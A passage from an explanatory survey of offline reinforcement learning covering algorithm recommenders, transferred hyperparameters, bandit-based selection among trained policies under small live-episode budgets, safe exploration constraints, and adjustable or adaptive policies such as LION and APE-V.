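Default settings don't determine which algorithm to use. Omi and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict how well each of their ten algorithms would do on a dataset. Its inputs include the source of the data, the average episode length and the distribution of returns, all available to an operator without live trials. The method then recommends three algorithms.

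The researchers tested it on the continuous-control datasets, each time leaving out every dataset from the target's family of environments. Its three recommendations included the best algorithm on 63% of datasets, compared with 47% for a fixed list of the three algorithms that performed best on average. The best of its recommendations fell short of the true best by 0.030, compared with 0.091 for the fixed list.

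In a harder test, the researchers trained the forest without any datasets from one kind of source, such as human demonstrations or scripted controllers, and then used it to make recommendations for that source. Across 25 such datasets, the recommendations included the winner on 64%, compared with 32% for the fixed list, and the shortfall was 0.073 instead of 0.194. The forest's rate was still 64% when the researchers also removed related environments.

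This is good evidence of transfer, but an operator who picked a model from the first test alone might have picked the wrong one. A closely related model did slightly better than the forest on that test, but on unseen sources it included the winner on only 28% of datasets, worse than the fixed list. The researchers could see this because they had already run every algorithm.

The recommender predicts each algorithm's score after extensive tuning, which a fully offline operator can't do, and the best algorithm after tuning may not be the best with default settings. The reported shortfalls also depend on trying all three recommended algorithms live and keeping the best, which the operator can't do either.

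### Moving the sweep to other environments

Transferred defaults don't remove the live sweep but move it to other tasks. Omi and colleagues used nearly a million GPU-hours and evaluated their policies in the environments that defined the tasks. Moving the sweep is still valuable, because a simulated robot can fall over millions of times without hurting anyone, and one group can run the sweep and let everyone else use the results. Using transferred defaults also fits the definition of zero-shot deployment, which allows prior knowledge as well as the log.

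The objection is much stronger when researchers tune on a benchmark and then report scores on the same benchmark. Fujimoto and Gu removed the small implementation changes that CQL and another algorithm, Fisher-BRC, make to their underlying online method, and performance dropped sharply on many tasks. Neither algorithm's paper mentions separate tasks for development and testing, so Fujimoto and Gu assume that the developers made the changes with the test datasets in mind. The same concern applies to Fujimoto and Gu's own α of 2.5, since they report its effects only on the benchmark they used for their main results.

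The hardest case is a target task unlike any known one. None of the 114 datasets contains patient records or readings from an industrial plant. Omi and colleagues tested the recommender on unseen kinds of data but did not test the defaults this way. They found that rankings of algorithms on data from different sources agreed poorly, with an average Kendall correlation of only about 0.17, compared with 0.26 for randomly chosen groups of datasets of the same sizes. If the best algorithm depends on who or what produced the data, the best settings probably do too.

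An operator could apply the recipe to a few simulators that resemble the target in reward scale, episode length and log quality, then check how much the good values vary between them. If similar learning rates work well in every simulator, a rate in that range is a reasonable choice for the target. If the good penalties range from 0.0001 to 1, their median is a poor guide to a new task, and a value from the more cautious end at least keeps the policy near a known level of performance. The operator can then measure, without live trials, how far the trained policy's actions lie from the logged ones, and retrain with more caution if the distance is too large.

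### One setting per domain

Many researchers now use one setting for each family of tasks, as Zhao and Chen did in November 2026 with these values from IQL and a related algorithm.

| Domain | Expectile τ | Inverse temperature β |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 0.7 | 3 |
| AntMaze | 0.9 | 10 |
| Kitchen (a robot arm doing household tasks) | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Kostrikov and colleagues used exactly these values in 2021 for the same three D4RL domains. They don't explain how they chose the values, but they plot AntMaze returns against τ, so they had seen how the choice affected live performance. The 2026 experiments may therefore benefit from earlier tuning on the same tasks, and they do not test whether the values would work in a new domain.

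The values have become conventions. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) describes the expectile as "typically 0.7", and the sample code in a textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses 0.7 by default. An operator who keeps that default for a maze-like task may get much worse results than with 0.9. The value of β varies by a factor of 20 across the three domains, and the table doesn't show which row applies to a water-treatment plant.

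Other algorithms may depend more on tuning for each task. When Zhao and Chen ran ACTIVE, a variant of IQL, with one setting per domain, its total Kitchen score was 183.5, compared with the published 213.2. They could reproduce the published performance with task-specific settings. IQL's total rose from 159.8 to 173.5, but the shared values were originally IQL's, which favors IQL in the comparison.

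A shared setting reduces performance only slightly within a familiar domain. The next table compares it with choosing the best of several values of τ after measuring their live returns, and with Zhao and Chen's method for combining four critics.

| Domain and number of datasets | Total score with one setting | Best τ in hindsight | Four critics combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, 9 | 693 | 727 | 733 |
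| AntMaze, 6 | 372 | 399 | 404 |
| Kitchen, 3 | 174 | 185 | 184 |

Choosing the settings in hindsight raised the total scores by 5% to 7%. Part of that gain is luck, because the choice was made separately for each training run and so favoured runs that happened to score well.

The combined method uses a score that an operator can compute from the log. In each state, the score compares the average distance from V(s) of the logged actions rated below it with the average distance of all logged actions. A high ratio suggests that only a few good actions are rated above V(s). The score is lower if these distances don't fit a relation that holds for any true expectile. When Zhao and Chen used the score to choose among five critics, it picked the best one on 14 of 18 datasets. Always choosing the highest τ and always choosing the lowest training loss each picked the best on five.

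This is a promising way to set τ offline, but it needs critics trained with a sensible range of τ values. The combined method used τ from 0.6 to 0.9, and extending the range to include 0.5 and 0.95 substantially lowered the locomotion and Kitchen scores. The evidence for the narrower range comes from returns measured by running policies in the D4RL environments.

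## Choosing among trained policies with a small budget of live episodes

An operator who can run a few live episodes can train candidate policies offline and then choose among them with a short trial, instead of relying on the log alone. Paine and colleagues used 100 episodes per policy to measure true values. At that rate, a trial of only 20 candidates would take 2,000 episodes, many of them on policies that already looked bad after a few runs. Researchers therefore use methods that select which policy to run next after each episode.

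### The upper-confidence-bound rule

This is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule runs each policy once, then repeatedly runs the one with the highest score:

score = average return so far + c√(ln N / n)

N is the total number of episodes so far, n is the number for this policy, and c sets the weight given to uncertainty. The second term is large for policies with few episodes, so a policy can be run again either because it has done well or because it has rarely been tested.

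In this invented example, c is 20 and three policies have returned 45 (A), 62 (B) and 25 (C) in their first episodes.

| Episode | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Policy run | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66 | 83 | 46 | B | 40 |
| 5 | 69 | 68 | 49 | A | 71 |
| 6 | 76 | 69 | 50 | A | 61 |
| 7 | 74 | 70 | 52 | A | 55 |

After one episode each, B looked best. After seven episodes in total, A averages 58 over four and B averages 51 over two, so the operator would deploy A. C has had only one episode, and if the averages stayed the same, it would not get a second until about the 50th episode overall.

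Suppose the true values of A, B and C are 60, 50 and 30. Deploying A gives a *simple regret* of 0 because it is the best policy. The *cumulative regret* is the total value lost during the trial by running worse policies. Two episodes of B lose 10 each and one episode of C loses 30, for a total of 50. Most studies of policy selection report only simple regret.

### Starting from the log and sharing results

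With 200 candidates, the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule uses its first 200 episodes to run each policy once. The method in *Active Offline Policy Selection* (Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by starting from off-policy estimates and using each live result to update the estimates for similar policies.

The method treats a policy's FQE estimate as one more noisy measurement of its value. In the simplest version of the model, the estimate counts as a number of live episodes equal to the variance of a single episode's return divided by the variance of FQE's error. If returns have three times the standard deviation of FQE's errors, the estimate counts as nine episodes. The model fits both variances as the results come in.

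A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that treats the candidates' values as correlated, uses each policy's returns to update the estimates for the others. The correlation between two policies is exp(−d/l), where d is the average distance between the actions they choose in 1,000 states from the log, and l is a fitted constant. Suppose every policy starts with an expected value of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and single returns also have a standard deviation of 10. If one policy returns 80, its expected value rises to 65. The expected values of policies that haven't been run rise too, to 62 for one that has a correlation of 0.8 with the first policy and to 51.5 for one with a correlation of 0.1. The next episode runs the policy for which the expected value plus five standard deviations is highest.

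The experiments tested the method on nine simulated control tasks with 50 candidate policies each, and on four robot-arm tasks and three Atari games with 200 each. On the robot-arm tasks, the method cut FQE's regret by more than half in under 100 episodes, too few to run even half the candidates once. Testing every candidate for 100 episodes would have taken 20,000 episodes.

Both parts of the method contributed to this saving. Without FQE, the method still had higher regret after 100 episodes on the robot-arm tasks than simply choosing FQE's top policy. Without sharing, regret stayed high until each of the 200 policies had run once. Increasing the number of candidates from 25 to 200 barely affected the full method, because the larger sets were about as diverse as the smaller ones.

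FQE was a good starting point on many of these tasks, and on two robot-arm tasks its top choice was already close to the best. Poor estimates can make the final choice worse. On the control tasks, for example, 50 live episodes improved on the initial ranking from importance sampling, but ignoring the log could have given a better result. The method also has no rule for when to stop, so an operator could use live episodes to confirm a choice that was already right.

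Konyushkova and colleagues also tested the method on a physical robot arm that stacks objects, drawing 20 candidates at a time from 36 policies. FQE ranked these policies very well, and the method improved on FQE's choice after fewer than 200 evaluations. Each evaluation was one stacking attempt with each of five groups of objects, so 200 evaluations require 1,000 attempts. That is feasible for a robot in a laboratory, but it is not a small budget for most other systems.

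The selection method has its own settings, including how to measure the similarity between policies. The researchers chose this measure using the true returns of policies on three of the control tasks, then reused it on the other tasks with small changes. On Atari, where actions are discrete, they counted how often two policies chose different actions, and on the physical robot they normalised each component of the action by its variance. An operator may therefore need to adapt the measure to a new system.

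### The best algorithm depends on the budget

An operator also has to decide which algorithm should produce the candidates, and the answer can change with the number of policies the trial can cover. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov calculate the expected return of the best of B policies picked at random. If an algorithm's N policies have returns v₁ ≤ v₂ ≤ … ≤ v_N, it is

Σ vᵢ [(i/N)^B − ((i − 1)/N)^B]

The formula allows the same policy to be picked more than once. Suppose one algorithm produces policies with returns of 10, 50 and 90, and another produces 55, 60 and 65. The steadier second algorithm is better if only one policy can be tested, with an expected return of 60 against 50, but the first is better if two can be tested, because the expected return of the better policy is then 68 against 62.

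This explains why behavioural cloning did better than conservative Q-learning (CQL) on Hopper in small trials but worse in large ones. Other algorithms also switched order as trials grew. On Hopper, critic-regularized regression did better than BREMEN, which learns a model of the environment, in trials of up to four policies, but worse in trials of eight.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov then gave cloning, CQL and TD3+BC equal numbers of hyperparameter settings on simulated energy management, stock trading and industrial control. Cloning was again competitive when only a few policies could be tested live, so its advantage did not depend on CQL's larger hyperparameter search in the earlier comparison.

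The best way to choose policies for the trial also varied with the trial's size. FQE did not consistently beat random choice, which was sometimes the best method in small trials. Picking the policies whose actions were closest to the logged ones often worked reasonably well in the energy and industrial tasks. This rule favours policies that safely copy the logged behaviour over those that improve on it, which is useful when the operator can test only a few policies.

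### One noisy episode per trial

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov count the policies tested, not the episodes, and assume that each test gives an accurate value. In their own experiments, each value came from 100 episodes per training seed. Jackson and colleagues instead count every episode, in a procedure that simulates many short trials:

1. Train 20 policies with one algorithm on one dataset, drawing the hyperparameters at random from fixed ranges.
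2. Run each policy for many episodes and save the returns.
3. Draw eight of the 20 policies and let a UCB bandit choose among them. Each trial reveals one saved return.
4. After each trial, record the true average return of the policy that currently looks best.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 500 times and average the results.

They applied this procedure to ten algorithms on nine datasets covering simulated walking and running robots, a robotic hand, a kitchen and mazes. No algorithm did well on every dataset. ReBRAC and implicit Q-learning (IQL) were the strongest existing methods. ReBRAC came first for at least one trial length on five datasets, and IQL did so on four. On the six datasets that did not involve locomotion, the three methods that learn a model of the environment never ranked above sixth and failed to beat behavioural cloning.

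The 500 repetitions reuse the same 20 policies, so they measure random variation between trials but not between training runs. Training 20 new policies could change close rankings.

On hopper-medium, a log from a moderately skilled Hopper policy, at first running more episodes made the choice worse. Some of the ReBRAC policies there were distractors, with a lower average return than their rivals but a higher best return. An invented example shows how they cause the problem. Four good policies always earn 90, and four distractors earn 100 in 40% of episodes and 50 in the rest, averaging 70. After one episode in total, the operator can only choose the policy that has run, whose expected true value is 80. After one episode of each policy, there is an 87% chance (1 − 0.6⁴) that at least one distractor has scored 100, and the expected true value of the leading policy falls to about 73.

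As more episodes are run, the distractors' averages fall, which exposes them. But the early dip was larger when the trial included more candidates, since each additional distractor could get a lucky score. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of candidates to suit the episode budget. An operator with ten episodes may do better with three candidates than with eight.

The procedure also helped them develop a new algorithm, TD3-AWR, which modifies ReBRAC by replacing its policy's penalty for leaving the logged actions with IQL's weighted copying of those actions. TD3-AWR beat ReBRAC at every trial length on six of the nine datasets and lost at every length on one. It beat IQL at every length on seven. Although its search covered more hyperparameters than ReBRAC's, it was ahead of ReBRAC on some datasets after only a few episodes.

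### Dividing a budget between testing and fine-tuning

An operator can also use live episodes to continue training a policy. Two papers published in May and July 2026 treat testing and fine-tuning as competing uses of one budget. A policy's current return is a poor predictor of how much fine-tuning will improve it. Some policies get better, while others stall or get worse, and the outcome can change with the random seed.

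In *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets*, Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained 16 candidate policies on each of 16 logs from four simulated robots. The candidates came from four algorithms, each with two learning rates and two batch sizes. In each round of the live phase, the method fine-tunes one policy for 10,000 steps and then tests it for another 10,000 steps, which is ten full-length episodes.

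After each round, the method forecasts the policy's future returns with a model that predicts each return from the previous two and allows more uncertainty after a large prediction error. It simulates 100 futures, takes the 95th percentile of the returns in each future round, and scores the policy by the highest of these percentiles. The policy with the highest score runs in the next round. Untested policies all start with the behaviour policy's return as their score, and their off-policy estimates determine only the order in which they are tried.

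In the table, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the best return any candidate could have reached within the budget.

| Use of the budget | 160,000 steps | 320,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None: deploy the policy with the highest off-policy estimate | 31.0 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tune that policy only | 36.7 | 55.0 |
| Test all 16 equally and deploy the best | 78.5 | 75.1 |
| Adaptive testing and fine-tuning | 85.0 | 82.6 |

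Most of the gain came from testing the candidates. With the smaller budget, each candidate got about ten full-length episodes, and the chosen policy scored within half a point of the best candidate before fine-tuning. The adaptive method added another 6.5 points, even though the budget allowed only eight rounds for 16 candidates.

Whether fine-tuning helped depended on the logged data. On Hopper data from random actions, all the candidate policies were poor, and testing them without fine-tuning scored 3.8, compared with 62.1 for the adaptive method. On a mixture of medium and expert data from a simulated walker, testing alone scored 100, while fine-tuning the policy with the highest off-policy estimate reduced that policy's score from 22.7 to 6.1.

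The July paper, *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, extends the method to 23 datasets and simplifies the forecast. The method now fits a straight line to each policy's last few test results and projects it a few rounds ahead. It then subtracts the forecast from the best return found so far, divides the difference by the forecast's uncertainty, and runs the policy with the lowest ratio. If the best return is 70, a policy with a forecast of 65 and an uncertainty of 5 has a ratio of 1. A policy with a forecast of 50 and an uncertainty of 25 has a ratio of 0.8, so it runs next despite its lower forecast.

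This version fine-tunes every candidate once at the start and ignores off-policy estimates, which the researchers considered too inaccurate. Each round uses 4,000 steps for training and 1,000 for testing.

| Use of the budget | 750,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None: deploy a random candidate | 16.4 | 16.3 |
| None: deploy the best candidate, known in hindsight | 28.9 | 28.6 |
| Fine-tune one random candidate | 63.2 | 64.3 |
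| Fine-tune all 16 equally | 60.8 | 63.1 |
| Active selection and fine-tuning | 76.6 | 82.3 |

The method did least well on Ant, a four-legged robot, and Swimmer, a three-link one, where candidates often showed no improvement for a long time and the method could use up the whole budget looking for one that did. With the smaller budget, fine-tuning a single random candidate matched or beat the method on four of the 12 legged-robot datasets. On medium Hopper data, for example, the random candidate scored 55.4 and the method 45.7. Changing the number of past results used in the forecast lowered the method's average score by 1.3 to 5.6 points.

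A million steps is a large budget. It equals the size of the original log for most of these datasets, and for the legged robots it is at least 1,000 episodes.

Neither paper tests the simplest compromise, spending part of the budget on finding the best candidate and the rest on fine-tuning it. In the May experiments, about ten episodes per candidate were enough to find a policy close to the best, so this approach could be a strong competitor when the budget is 320,000 steps. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the adaptive methods' lead comes from their forecasts.

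### Harm during the trial

None of these methods limits the harm that a bad candidate does during its trial. Simple regret excludes performance during the trial, and cumulative regret counts one disastrous episode the same as many slightly disappointing ones. Fine-tuning adds to the risk because it keeps changing the policy, so a safe episode is weaker evidence that the next one will be safe.

Active selection reduces the number of bad episodes. In the experiments by Konyushkova and colleagues, the worst tenth of the candidates received 0.17% to 1.4% of the episodes, compared with 10.5% to 12% when all candidates ran equally often. But this reduction is only an average, and it depends on the initial estimates. On a simulated peg-insertion task, FQE greatly overestimated the policies trained without conservatism, and its top choice had a regret equal to 88% of the range between the best and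 worst policies. A trial that starts from such estimates is likely to run dangerous policies early.

Another line of research does set limits. *Conservative Bandits* (2016) introduced methods that explore while maintaining revenue, and *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) states the usual constraint. After every episode t, the total reward must be at least

(1 − α) · t · μ₀

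where μ₀ is the average reward of the current policy and α is the tolerated loss. Suppose the current policy earns 80 per episode, α is 0.1 and a candidate might earn nothing. Nine episodes of the current policy earn 720, exactly the minimum for ten episodes, so the operator can then afford one trial. With α at 0.01, it takes 99 episodes to afford one.

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends this constraint to sequential decisions. It also explains why a stricter rule, never earning less than the current policy would actually have earned, is impossible to meet: even an identical policy can earn less by chance.

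The safety constraint slows learning. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (2021) bounds cumulative regret, with an extra term for safety when the default action is not the best one. This term grows logarithmically with the length of the trial, while the main term grows roughly with its square root, so the safety term makes up the largest share of the bound in the short trials that offline learning calls for.

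A simpler approach, which *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* (2022) uses as a baseline, is to run the new policy with a small probability ε and the current one otherwise. If rewards are never negative, the expected total reward is at least 1 − ε times the current policy's. With ε at 5%, giving eight candidates ten episodes each takes about 1,600 episodes, 1,520 of them under the current policy. This spreads the harm over more episodes, but each of the 80 trial episodes can still go as badly as before. If a treatment now saves 90% of patients, accepting a 5% loss means accepting up to 4.5 more deaths per 100 patients.

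Protecting each live episode requires some evidence about a policy before it runs. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses off-policy estimates as this evidence, in problems with a single decision per episode. Over longer episodes, those estimates are often too unreliable. *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* (Shang, Barlier and colleagues, 2023) keeps every round safe with high probability but needs an additional exploration phase. Its method assumes that safety depends linearly on unknown parameters, so that trials of some options reveal the risk of others. There is no obvious set of features for which this assumption would hold for neural-network policies.

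Konyushkova and colleagues suggest constrained Bayesian optimisation, which could use the similarity between policies in the same way. The operator would start with policies close to the current one and run a new candidate only if a pessimistic estimate of its return was acceptable. However, their similarity measure compares actions only in logged states, so two policies that agree in all of those may still behave very differently in states outside the log.

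In their own experiments, they assume that a hardware controller will stop an unsafe policy before the episode ends, and the resulting low return discourages another trial of that policy. This can work for a robot arm, but a doctor may not see the effects of a harmful dose until it is too late to stop.

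## Policies that adjust themselves after deployment

An operator can deploy a single policy whose behaviour can change after deployment without retraining, instead of running several policies in a bandit trial to choose among them. In one approach, the policy takes the level of conservatism as an input, which the operator or a search program adjusts while the policy runs. In the other, the policy takes the history of the current episode as an input and changes its actions when the environment differs from what was inferred from the log.

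### One policy for every level of caution

*User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* introduced LION (Learning in Interactive Offline eNvironments), which researchers at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich designed for industrial control. LION's policy, π(s, λ), takes the state and a number λ between 0 and 1 as inputs. At λ = 0 it should copy the behaviour policy, and at λ = 1 it should maximise reward without restriction.

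Training has three steps:

1. Train a network, β, to predict the logged action in each state.
2. Train an ensemble of four networks to predict the reward and the next state.
3. Freeze these networks and train the policy in simulated episodes, drawing a new λ at random for each.

In the third step, the policy learns to maximise the average over simulated episodes of

Σₜ γᵗ [λ · e(sₜ, aₜ) − (1 − λ) · (aₜ − β(sₜ))²]

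Here e is the lowest reward that any of the four networks predicts, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit one network's mistake. When the researchers used the average prediction instead, returns at high λ fell more steeply on logs from the better behaviour policies. With a single network, they also fell earlier.

A one-step example shows how λ changes the best action. Suppose the behaviour policy's action is 0, actions range from −1 to 1, and the predicted reward equals the action. The objective is then λa − (1 − λ)a², which is highest at a = λ/(2(1 − λ)). The best action is 0 at λ = 0, 0.125 at λ = 0.2, 0.5 at λ = 0.5, and 1 at λ = 2/3 or above, and one network has to learn the best action for every λ.

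The researchers found the ends of the range hardest to learn. When they drew λ uniformly, the policy did not accurately reproduce the original behaviour at λ = 0, so they drew λ from a Beta(0.1, 0.1) distribution instead. This puts about 64% of draws within 0.01 of either end and only about 19% between 0.1 and 0.9. They also penalised departures from the logged actions at λ = 0, because simulated episodes can drift into states that the log does not contain, where β is unreliable.

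LION has no critic, so it depends on simulating whole episodes, which lasted 100 steps in its main tests. The researchers expect its models to become inaccurate on much longer tasks. They also tried adding λ to TD3+BC, which has a critic, but the resulting policy behaved the same way at every λ.

### Moving the level at run time

The operator starts at λ = 0 and checks that the policy behaves like the familiar one. If it does, the operator raises λ in small steps and returns to the last good level when performance drops. In the terms of Jackson and colleagues, this is selection after deployment, except that the operator chooses from a continuous range of levels instead of a few separate policies.

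The main tests of LION used 16 logs from the industrial benchmark, a simulated plant with delayed effects and hidden variables. Each log contained 100,000 interactions from a bad, mediocre or optimized behaviour policy, mixed with 0% to 100% random actions. As λ rose, the return usually climbed to a single peak and then fell. At its best λ, LION matched or beat the best of nine existing algorithms on 13 of the 16 logs. This comparison favours LION because finding the best λ required live runs at many values, while the other algorithms used their standard settings.

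A second test is closer to what an operator would do. The researchers raised λ by 0.05 at a time and stopped at the first drop in return. They ran the same kind of search over separate MOPO policies, each trained with a different uncertainty penalty, and over RvS, a policy that takes a target return as input. Returns are negative, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Log | LION's final λ | LION's return | MOPO's return | RvS's return |
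|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad policy, 40% random actions | 1.0 | −102.4 | −107.2 | −158.2 |
| Mediocre policy, no random actions | 0.2 | −70.8 | −87.8 | −86.6 |
| Optimized policy, 60% random actions | 0.35 | −58.9 | −72.4 | −61.9 |

MOPO's search never moved more than one step from its starting penalty. Policies trained separately often behaved very differently even when their penalties were almost equal, so a small step could cause a sudden drop in performance. The behavior of LION's single network changes more smoothly, which makes a step-by-step search practical. The three LION searches had to try 21, 6 and 9 levels.

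No theorem guarantees a single peak. In *Policy Regularization for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the dissertation that covers LION, Swazinna (2023) warns that real tasks and logs may differ from the benchmarks. The safe starting point, λ = 0, also depends on imitation. If several human operators produced the log using information that it does not record, no single network can copy them all, and the policy may be unfamiliar even at λ = 0.

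Other researchers have made the level adjustable. *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains a critic for every level of confidence, and the policy adjusts its level during an episode based on what it has observed. This method outperformed existing conservative algorithms on several tasks with discrete actions. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) steers a policy after training. Giving more weight to the original policy kept the combined policy closer to it and slightly improved the combined policy's worst outcomes, but the original policy alone was still the most conservative option.

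### A program that searches for the level

An engineer who supervises many machines may not have time to adjust λ on each. In *Automatic Trade-off Adaptation in Offline RL*, Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2023) therefore added a program that sets λ from the returns it observes. They called the combination AutoLION and compared seven search strategies on 19 datasets: the 16 industrial logs and one dataset for each of three simulated robots.

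They measured the final return, the best return found within a limited number of trials, and two kinds of regret. Regret against the behaviour policy is the average amount by which the trials' returns fall below that policy's return. Regret against the best λ is their average shortfall from the highest return any λ could give.

| Strategy | How it searches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious increase | Raises λ from 0 until the return falls below the previous one | Very low regret against the behaviour policy, but the lowest final return |
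| Increase to the behaviour policy's level | Raises λ from 0 until the return falls below the behaviour policy's | Regret against the behaviour policy close to zero and a high final return, but much worse with few trials |
| Greedy | Starts at λ = 1 and lowers it | High final return, but much worse with few trials |
| One-shot search | Tests a spread of levels chosen in advance | Best with few trials |
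| Differential evolution | Repeatedly combines and alters good levels | Lowest regret against the best λ |
| Particle swarm | Moves a group of levels towards the best ones found | Similar returns to the previous two, with more regret |
| NGOpt | Lets a software library choose the optimiser | Similar to particle swarm |

No strategy both found a good level quickly and stayed above the behaviour policy. An invented set of returns shows the conflict.

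| λ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 60 | 64 | 63 | 68 | 74 | 79 | 70 | 40 | 30 | 25 | 20 |

The cautious increase stops at 0.2, where the return drops from 64 to 63, and goes back to the previous level for a return of 64. The second strategy continues until the return falls below 60, which happens at 0.7, the eighth level it tries. It then goes back to 0.5 for a return of 79. Only one of its trials fell below the behaviour policy, by 20 points, so the average shortfall over the eight trials is 2.5. With a budget of only four trials, the second strategy would have stopped at 0.3 with a return of 68. A one-shot search that tests 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 finds the return of 79 within four trials, but two of them fall below the behaviour policy, and the average shortfall is 13.75.

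Swazinna and colleagues recommend the second strategy when the system should rarely do worse than before, the one-shot search when few trials are possible, and differential evolution as a compromise. But their regret measures are averages, so a score can be low even if one trial goes very badly. The second strategy also stops only after a level has done worse than the behaviour policy, and how much worse depends on how steeply returns fall.

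Noise makes the stopping rules less reliable. If λ had no effect and the returns differed only by chance, the cautious increase would still stop at its first step half the time. An operator could average several episodes at each level, but this uses more live episodes. Conditions also have to stay similar during the search. If a plant's raw material gets worse while λ is rising, the program may treat the resulting drop in returns as an effect of the new level.

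### Gaps in the log as a hidden variable

LION adjusts its behaviour along one scale, from copying the log to ignoring it. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) argue in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* that for some gaps in the log, no point on such a scale is good enough, because the best policy must learn from what happens during the episode.

They start from the fact that a log rarely identifies one environment. Many possible environments would have produced the same records but differ in states or actions that the log doesn't contain. Given some prior belief about which environments are likely, the log D determines a probability for each possible environment M. A policy's expected performance is then its average value over all of them:

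J_Bayes(π) = E_{M ~ P(M|D)}[J_M(π)]

This is the same as playing a game in which someone draws an environment at random before each episode and does not reveal which one it is. Each transition gives evidence about the environment, so the best action can depend on everything observed so far, even if the current state would be enough for someone who knew the environment. This game is called an *epistemic POMDP*, a partially observable Markov decision process in which the hidden variable is the identity of the environment, which the log does not fully determine.

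In a small example, an agent faces two doors, one of them locked. The log contains no attempts at either door, so each is equally likely to be the unlocked one. The agent has ten attempts, each of which reduces its reward by 0.1, and getting out adds 1. Trying the locked door leaves the agent in the same state.

| Policy | Chance of getting out | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Always tries the same door | 50% | −0.05 |
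| Picks a door at random each time | 99.9% | 0.80 |
| Tries one door, then the other | 100% | 0.85 |

The policy that always tries the same door either gets out on the first attempt or never gets out. More conservatism would not help, because the log supports both doors equally. The adaptive policy takes earlier attempts into account, so if the first door is locked, it tries the other and gets out in at most two attempts.

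Random choice does almost as well here because switching doors takes no time. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the gap can be much larger when switching takes time. In their construction, the agent starts in the middle of a corridor, n steps from either end, and gets a reward of −1 for every step. The exit is equally likely to be at either end. An adaptive agent walks to one end and, if there is no exit, walks back to the other, which takes n or 3n steps and 2n on average. If a policy sees only the agent's current position, its choices can't depend on whether the agent has already checked one end. Even if it chooses steps at random, it needs at least n²/2 on average. For n = 100, the adaptive agent takes 200 steps on average, and a policy that sees only the current position takes at least 5,000.

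Adaptation helps less when the log leaves little uncertainty. If the log showed that the left door was open 99% of the time, a fixed policy would get out in 99% of episodes, and an adaptive one could add only one percentage point. Adaptation also helps less if the agent never considers the alternative. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a driver who has records of a few trips along side streets, which may be quicker than the main road. An adaptive driver can try a side street and turn back if it is blocked. Without any such trips in the log, Ghosh and colleagues would expect no improvement over staying on the main road.

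### Critics that gain and lose influence

Calculating the probability of every possible environment is impractical, so Ghosh and colleagues use an ensemble of critics as a substitute. Their algorithm, APE-V (Adaptive Policies with Ensembles of Value functions), treats each critic as one guess about the environment. It keeps a weight for each critic, and the policy receives these weights along with the state. During an episode, the algorithm works as follows:

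1. Give all the critics equal weight.
2. Take the action that the policy recommends for the current state and weights.
3. Calculate each critic's temporal-difference error δ on the observed transition.
4. Multiply each critic's weight by exp(−δ²), rescale the weights to add up to 1, and return to step 2.

Suppose two critics start with weights of 0.5 and make errors of 1.5 and 0.5. The multipliers are 0.105 and 0.779, so the new weights, rescaled to sum to 1, are 0.12 and 0.88, and the policy mostly follows the second critic. In training, the algorithm draws the weights at random and trains the policy to choose actions with a high weighted average of the critics' values. It also trains the critics to account for how the weights will change after each transition, so that their value estimates include the benefit of the information an action brings.

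The rule has two weaknesses. First, how fast the policy adapts depends on the scale of the rewards, and the published rule has no coefficient to correct for this. If every reward were ten times larger, the errors would be 15 and 5, and the first critic's weight would fall to practically zero after one transition. Second, random outcomes can skew the weights, just as they skew the results when an operator compares evaluators by their squared temporal-difference errors.

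The clearest gains came on a task designed to require adaptation. A room has four doors, and a photograph of an airplane, car, ship or truck indicates which one is open. An agent that misclassifies the photograph has 50 steps to try other doors. APE-V had the highest success rate and often got out even when only one of its five critics had classified the photograph correctly. Applying the reweighting rule only at test time, to critics trained without it, produced much of the gain. A conservative version, which lowered the estimated value of any action on which the critics disagreed, did worse than a single critic. It tended to stand still because every door received a low value from at least one critic.

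APE-V's gains were smaller on picture-based mazes. After training on 200 mazes, it solved 31% of new ones, compared with 23% for a conservative ensemble and 24% for a single critic. With 1,000 training mazes, the figures were 79%, 75% and 75%, and the uncertainty in each was about as large as the difference between them.

On the standard D4RL robot data, APE-V had little or no advantage over SAC-N, the conservative algorithm it builds on. It scored between 0.7 and 4.2 points higher on four of the five datasets in the main comparison and 3.3 points lower on the fifth. On the three datasets that mix medium and expert behaviour, it scored between 1.3 and 6 points lower. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that there are seldom several plausible strategies for these datasets.

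### Long simulations in place of a penalty

APE-V still relied on conservative critics. NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian", drops the conservative penalties and trains a policy with memory in an ensemble of learned simulators. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, first posted in December 2025.

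Suppose a gambler can choose between two slot machines 100 times, and the log contains plays of only the first machine, which pays out half the time. A policy with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always plays the first machine and wins 50 times on average. An adaptive policy tries the second machine, keeps playing it if it is better, and otherwise returns to the first. If the adaptive policy needs ten tries to tell which is better, it wins 47 times on average when the second machine pays out 20% of the time, and 80 times when that machine pays out 80% of the time.

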